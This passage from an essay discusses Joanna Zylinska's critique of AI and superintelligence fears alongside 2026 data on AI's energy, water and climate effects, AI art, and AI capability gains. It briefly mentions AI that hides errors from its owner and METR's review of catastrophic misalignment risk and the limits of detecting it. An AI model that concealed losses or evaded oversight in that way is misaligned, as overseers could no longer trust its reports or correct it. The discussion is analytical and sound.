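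The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) gives the IEA's earlier figures, in which electricity for data centres emits 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 0.4 percent of the 41.6 billion tonnes emitted worldwide. The IEA then expected 300 million tonnes in 2035 and now expects about 350 million, or 2 percent of emissions from the power sector.

These numbers may be too low. *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026) reports on a Harvard study in *Nature Sustainability* that modelled 403 of the largest US data centres from May 2024 to April 2025. The study estimated that the centres used 82 TWh, more than half of it from fossil fuels, and caused 25.7 million tonnes of emissions, two to three times what earlier studies had found. Even if the true world figure were three times as high, data centres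 would cause about 1.3 percent of global emissions, and cars, cement, coal plants and cattle would still be more important causes of the climate crisis.

Water use is harder to judge from global totals. Water Online's *Rising Emissions, Depleting Water And Vanishing Land* reports a UN University forecast that AI's water use will match the needs of 1.3 billion people by 2030. Sustainability Online's *Enverus challenges assumptions about AI water consumption* (2026) reports that AI data centres have a smaller water footprint than golf or almond milk, a comparison made by Enverus, which sells energy analytics. Both could be right, because farming and industry use far more water than households do. Neither comparison shows whether a particular town has enough water for a data centre. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that residents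 of Johor, Malaysia, protested in February over AI infrastructure's water use. Chatham House's *AI's environmental footprint is growing in developing and emerging economies* (2026) warns that environmental governance is failing to keep up with construction and calls for clearer rules on water use.

The IEA's concern about minerals is mainly supply. A few producers, notably China, control materials needed for advanced power electronics, and trade restrictions have already affected some of these materials. This is a problem for the people who build data centres, but the IEA's focus on supply leaves out the miners with whom Crawford and Joler began. AI's share of the damage at mines also remains much harder to state than its share of electricity use.

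The figures support Zylinska's claim that AI has a large material footprint, but they don't show that AI is a leading cause of the planetary crisis. They fit her feminist counterapocalypse better, because even a small share of the global damage can seriously burden the people who live near it.

### Could AI save more than it uses?

Tegmark hoped that AI would provide technology for dealing with the climate, and there is now some evidence for a modest version of that hope. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, or 3 percent of the world's final energy consumption. It expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3.4 exajoules, so the possible saving is nearly four times as large. The saving would come from measures that don't require a superintelligence, such as running factories more efficiently and getting more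 out of existing power grids.

AI could also help with adaptation. Grid operators use it to monitor transformers and other equipment to prevent failures. The IEA warned that a strong El Niño in 2026 could raise demand for cooling while cutting hydropower and wind generation in some regions, and preventing failures matters more when a grid is under that strain. The IEA doesn't estimate how much harm such monitoring would prevent.

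The energy industry is far from realising the potential 13 exajoules. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their biggest obstacle. Open data policies cover only 10 percent of the world's electricity consumption, and many companies also worry about privacy and cyberattacks. Meanwhile, data centres are already going up, some with their own gas-fired generators. When governments and companies launched a voluntary clean-power pledge for data centres at the COP31 climate talks in November 2026, the UN climate chief Simon Stiell said that "claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now", as Borenstein and McDermott report.

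AI could also make people richer, which could cancel out the energy it saves. The IEA calculates that AI-driven economic growth could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035, about as much as the 3 percent that AI might save. It concludes that energy policy and energy technology will matter much more than either effect. These figures partly support Zylinska's distrust of technical fixes that leave economic growth alone. They also suggest that a government could get much of the benefit by changing its energy policy, whatever happens to AI.

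## What does she put in place of superintelligence scenarios, and does it still hold?

Zylinska wants people to worry less about what a superintelligence might do and more about what AI does now. She also wants them to focus on the groups that AI harms most instead of picturing a single humanity under threat. She asks for regulation, politics and better stories in place of the technical fixes that engineers offer. Much of this still holds in late 2026, but her case for ranking AI catastrophe so low is now much weaker, because it assumed that AI only recognised patterns and that its dangers were mostly guesswork.

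### The "AI present"

In the conclusion of *AI Art*, Zylinska writes that "the AI present" should trouble people more than AI futures. Her first concern is what Shoshana Zuboff calls "surveillance capitalism", in which companies collect more data about people's behaviour than they need to run a service, and profit from the surplus. She also worries about work, because she expects software to take over jobs in journalism and data analysis and distrusts the reassurance that "we" will simply have more free time.

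Her discussion of the artist Trevor Paglen shows what she means by surveillance. For *It Began as a Military Experiment* (2017), Paglen chose portraits from a database of faces that the US military research agency DARPA had commissioned to help develop face recognition. Small white marks, visible only up close, show where an algorithm has located key points on each face. Some researchers think they can fix bias in such systems with more varied pictures or better-trained labellers. Zylinska has a more basic objection to using a data set to decide in advance who may cross a border or borrow money. The distinction is useful because a face-recognition system that made no mistakes would satisfy those researchers but still let a government track everyone.

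Zylinska (2025) puts the point more strongly in *Bio-AI*, arguing that AI already affects who survives through the resources it consumes, the data it extracts and the social relations it changes. She applies the philosopher Achille Mbembe's term "necropolitics", the power of states and companies to decide who may live and who must die, to predictive policing and automated government, though she notes that Mbembe was not writing specifically about AI. The term fits autonomous weapons much better than credit scoring.

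### Whose apocalypse?

In 2021 Zylinska told Celis and Ortuzar Kunstmann that an apocalypse strikes people unequally and at different times, and that many groups have already lived through one. She made a similar point about technology, observing that different people are policed very differently. This thinking underlies her feminist counterapocalypse and explains her dislike of warnings addressed to humanity as a whole.

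People who worry about existential risk can reasonably answer that extinction is a different kind of loss, however unequal earlier losses were. Survivors of conquest or enslavement could remember what had happened, rebuild and demand redress, but extinction would leave nobody to do any of this. Zylinska doesn't address this argument. Her point works better against the idea that anything short of extinction is tolerable. It would also apply to many AI disasters, since countries with weak hospitals and poorly protected power grids would probably suffer first.

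### Alignment with whom?

Zylinska's objection to alignment also comes from her distrust of the idea of a unified humanity. She doubts that humans have ever shared a set of goals, and points out that they have built political systems that treat some lives as worth more than others. In the 2021 interview she added that centuries of ethics had produced no agreement on how to live. If she is right, a machine "aligned with humans" would in practice follow the values of whoever set its goals.

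One reply is that alignment involves two tasks. Choosing a machine's goals is political, and people will go on disagreeing about it. Getting the machine to pursue its goals reliably, report its mistakes and stop when told to is largely technical. Researchers can work on the second task without a shared theory of the good life. People with opposite views on religion or taxes, for example, can agree that a bookkeeping program shouldn't hide a loss from its owner.

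Zylinska's later ethics supports this reply. *Bio-AI* draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that ethics begins with a responsibility to other people that no fixed rules can settle in advance. Zylinska asks people to negotiate between competing demands and minimize harm, but she doesn't expect them to agree on values first. If people can act responsibly without that agreement, so can those who design machines.

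A machine that did exactly what its owner wanted would serve harmful aims too, and it could give that owner great power over everyone else. Zylinska's question about whose goals count would therefore become more urgent if alignment research succeeded. Her objection doesn't justify giving up on that research, but it is a good reason not to let the companies doing it choose the goals.

### Regulation and stories

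In chapter 2, Zylinska complains that companies hire moral philosophers and advertise their "ethical values" while trying to get round national laws. She thinks "old-school" regulation would deal with many problems better than AI ethics does. In *Talking to Joanna Zylinska. The artificial intelligence in artistic creation* (2023), she told Vertedor that a company can tick the ethics box by showing it has "considered" bias or hate speech, and then carry on until the European Union, the US Congress or trade unions tell it to stop.

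She doesn't say what the laws should require. Regulation is also compatible with worrying about superintelligence, because a parliament can both restrict face recognition and demand safety tests before a company releases a powerful model. She and Tegmark could easily be allies on regulation.

Zylinska's interest in stories comes partly from Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots must avoid harming humans, obey orders and protect themselves, in that order of priority. She finds these laws mechanical and naive as rules, but she admires Asimov for doing ethics through fiction. She asks artists to tell "better stories about AI" while questioning what "better" means. Asimov's robots often follow the laws with unwelcome results, so his stories are also early illustrations of the worry about alignment that she plays down.

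### A clock and a shapeshifter

Chapter 3 contrasts two kinds of art. *The Climate Clock*, by the Montreal studio reImagine AI and the Human Impact Lab, is a projected countdown to dangerous levels of global warming. When Zylinska was writing, it showed 14 years until 1.5°C of warming and 27 until 2°C. The studio listed Google among its partners, and she considers the tech industry's help with such projects a token gesture. Zylinska argues that the clock reinforces the message that "time is on our side", because it replaces the prospect of life disappearing with neat, palatable digits.

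A countdown can also frighten people, and she cites no research on how viewers reacted to this one. Her own imperative for humans to act "while there is still time" also implies a countdown. The clock's numbers do look too optimistic now. Fourteen years from 2019 is 2033, yet Copernicus already expects a four-year average above 1.5°C. Only a longer average could prove the clock wrong, but anyone who relaxed because of the clock was mistaken.

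Zylinska prefers *Shapeshifting AI* and *Shadow Glass*, two works by the feminist collective VoidLab that appeared at the 2017 Ars Electronica festival in Linz, in an exhibition called "Feminist Climate Change: Beyond the Binary". According to a review in Burlington Contemporary, VoidLab set audio from interviews about hidden threats, such as discrimination by technology, to hallucinatory animations of figures and fractals. In *Shapeshifting AI* a machine voice recites fragments of an interview with the writer Nora Khan, including a line about alienation as "a source of power" for people society has already alienated. Zylinska values the work because it breaks up the "us" in stories of us against the machines.

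Neither work uses AI in any important way. Zylinska calls them art about AI, and she says VoidLab shows the way "at least conceptually". Her descriptions of them have little to do with the climate beyond the exhibition's title. They address the part of the imperative already in her 2018 blog post, the challenge to the idea of a uniform humanity, while the clock she dislikes is about warming. An artist who took the whole imperative seriously would have to combine that challenge with climate change, for instance by showing whose homes flood first.

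### Art for another intelligence

The Estonian artist Katja Novitskova comes closer to combining them. Her installation *If Only You Could See What I've Seen with Your Eyes* opened at the Venice Biennale in 2017 and later travelled to Tallinn and London. Visitors walked among an eyeless polar bear cutout, writhing wires and empty electronic cradles. Diagrams of extinction hung near labels such as "bias encoded" and "wild type mutant". The critic Toke Lykkeberg called it "art for another intelligence", since an algorithm could identify each piece of data at once, while human visitors only became aware of how little they knew.

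The theorist Claire Colebrook argues that art about a world without humans usually reassures its human audience, who are still there to look at it. Zylinska thinks Novitskova's installation avoids this by making visitors feel that the work is meant for someone else. But a world in which machines communicate with one another beside empty cradles is close to the superintelligence stories Zylinska criticises. She evidently doesn't mind speculation about machines that outlast people, as long as it unsettles the audience and doesn't promise a rescue.

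Zylinska is modest about what any of this can achieve. She distrusts "bombastic" claims that art causes change by revealing injustice, and notes that people already know Amazon and Google are watching them, yet very few leave. She thinks art can change how people perceive themselves and their machines. She told Vertedor that it could also help people "become unstuck" when the planetary crisis paralyses them, though she complained of exhibitions that only wallow in ruin. If art can do so little on its own, most of the response to the imperative has to come from politics, which she discusses in the least detail.

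### From Candy Crush to data animism

In 2020 Zylinska was scathing about the swirling, colourful images that artists made with neural networks. She compared much of this work to Candy Crush, a mobile puzzle game, and thought it served as publicity for its corporate sponsors. In *After AI Art* she called *AI Art* "polemical", and by 2023 she thought the field was maturing.

*Bio-AI* goes further and finds some value in the spectacle itself. Zylinska's main example is Refik Anadol, who fills huge screens with moving, AI-generated flowers and corals. For *Echoes of the Earth: Living Archive*, at London's Serpentine gallery in 2024, he used data on plants, fungi and animals from more than 16 rainforest sites. She still wonders whether such a project resembles carbon offsetting, since it celebrates nature with industrial-scale computing. But she now thinks that visitors who sway along with the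 pixels may share a sense of being alive, as early cinema audiences did when a train rushed towards them on the screen.

She calls this "data animism". Animism means relating to plants, spirits or objects as living or sentient beings, and in her account audiences give AI images a similar kind of life. An "ethical" data animism would add responsibility for the living things the images sample and the ecologies the computing damages. She admits that pleasure doesn't automatically lead to responsibility and that "very few" will take that step, and she offers no evidence from visitors that anyone has. The title of *AI art and the foreclosure of ecological agency* (2025), a chapter critiquing *Echoes of the Earth*, suggests the opposite view.

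Zylinska explains in a note that she no longer wants to criticise AI from outside, because everyone is now inside what the artist Helena Sarin calls "the AI loop". She looks instead for small possibilities within it. The change is sensible, but it weakens her earlier verdict on *The Climate Clock*. If Anadol's rainforests can lead a few visitors to think about their responsibilities, a countdown to 2°C might do the same.

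### How readers responded

Few published responses to the book discuss the Anthropocene imperative. The reviewer in Burlington Contemporary does, noting that Zylinska introduces it as a matter of climate change but then "pivots" to other social dangers, such as the loss of privacy and the treatment of digital workers. The reviewer doesn't treat this as a fault and finds the overall argument compelling. It could be a fault, though, because a term that covers both climate change and smart speakers is hard to use as a test of anything.

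Other readers took up her criticism of AI art. In *AI Delivered*, the curator Zhang (2021) quoted the Candy Crush passage at length in a keynote speech and then offered "a defense in the name of AI", without mentioning the imperative. Celis and Ortuzar Kunstmann asked her about creativity, authorship and labour. Vertedor asked about the Anthropocene and the planetary crisis, but not about the second meaning of AI.

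### Pattern recognition and speculation in 2026

Zylinska granted in chapter 3 that AI could become dangerous to everyone, and in 2025 she still counted human extinction among the "justifiable concerns" about AI. She gave that danger lower priority because she thought it was remote. In chapter 2 she repeated Andrew Ng's joke that he doesn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. She took it as a call for restraint in talking about AI, based on a realistic view of the technology.

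Zylinska described new AI as "first and foremost a sophisticated agent of pattern recognition", with examples including cat faces in videos, autocomplete and the board game Go. The description was fair for the systems of the time but is much less informative now. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, was proved with AI in November 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard some computing problems are, with a machine-checked proof that Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

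Even if these systems only find patterns, that is enough to settle questions that defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years, so describing them this way doesn't show what AI can't do. Zylinska would also have trouble insisting on that description, since she told Vertedor that human creativity "has perhaps always been algorithmic". She has since moved away from it, and *Bio-AI* lists decision-making and, "some claim", understanding among AI's capacities.

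Skill at mathematics doesn't make a system dangerous, but it does affect how soon people should expect AGI. In 2020 Zylinska wrote, citing Tegmark, that no one seriously believed "proper AI" would arrive any time soon. Shane Legg now puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Although Legg co-founded Google DeepMind, which builds these systems, and his forecast is about a minimal AGI, not a superintelligence, Ng's comparison with Mars no longer works.

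Her other premise, that the threats were "mainly speculation", holds up to a point. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, examined the AI company Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right. This supports Zylinska, because the catastrophe remains a possibility while climate damage is a fact. But METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and that protection would weaken as models improved. It gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

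Some dangers are no longer speculative. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all it had seen. This danger comes from criminals, not from a machine with its own goals, so it belongs in Zylinska's AI present, which should include security as well as surveillance and work.

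Zylinska's low ranking of AI catastrophe and her remark that AI researchers find it "more fun" to go on playing their computer games both depend on the premises that AI is weak and that advanced AI is distant. Neither premise is convincing now, but the rest of her case doesn't need them. Face recognition can harm people whether or not another system can prove theorems. More capable AI makes it more important to ask whose goals it serves, and it also strengthens her argument for regulation. The climate part of her case never depended on AI's abilities, and the warming since 2020 has supported it.

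Governments can address present harms, the climate and the loss of control over AI at the same time. One law for large AI developers could limit surveillance, make them publish their energy and water use, and give outside experts access to test their models. Different specialists would do most of the work on each problem, and public concern about one needn't reduce concern about the others, as the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest for AI's own harms. But money and parliamentary time are limited, and some policies help with one problem while making another worse. For example, a cap on new data centres would hold down emissions and might give safety researchers more time, but it could delay the energy savings that AI may bring.
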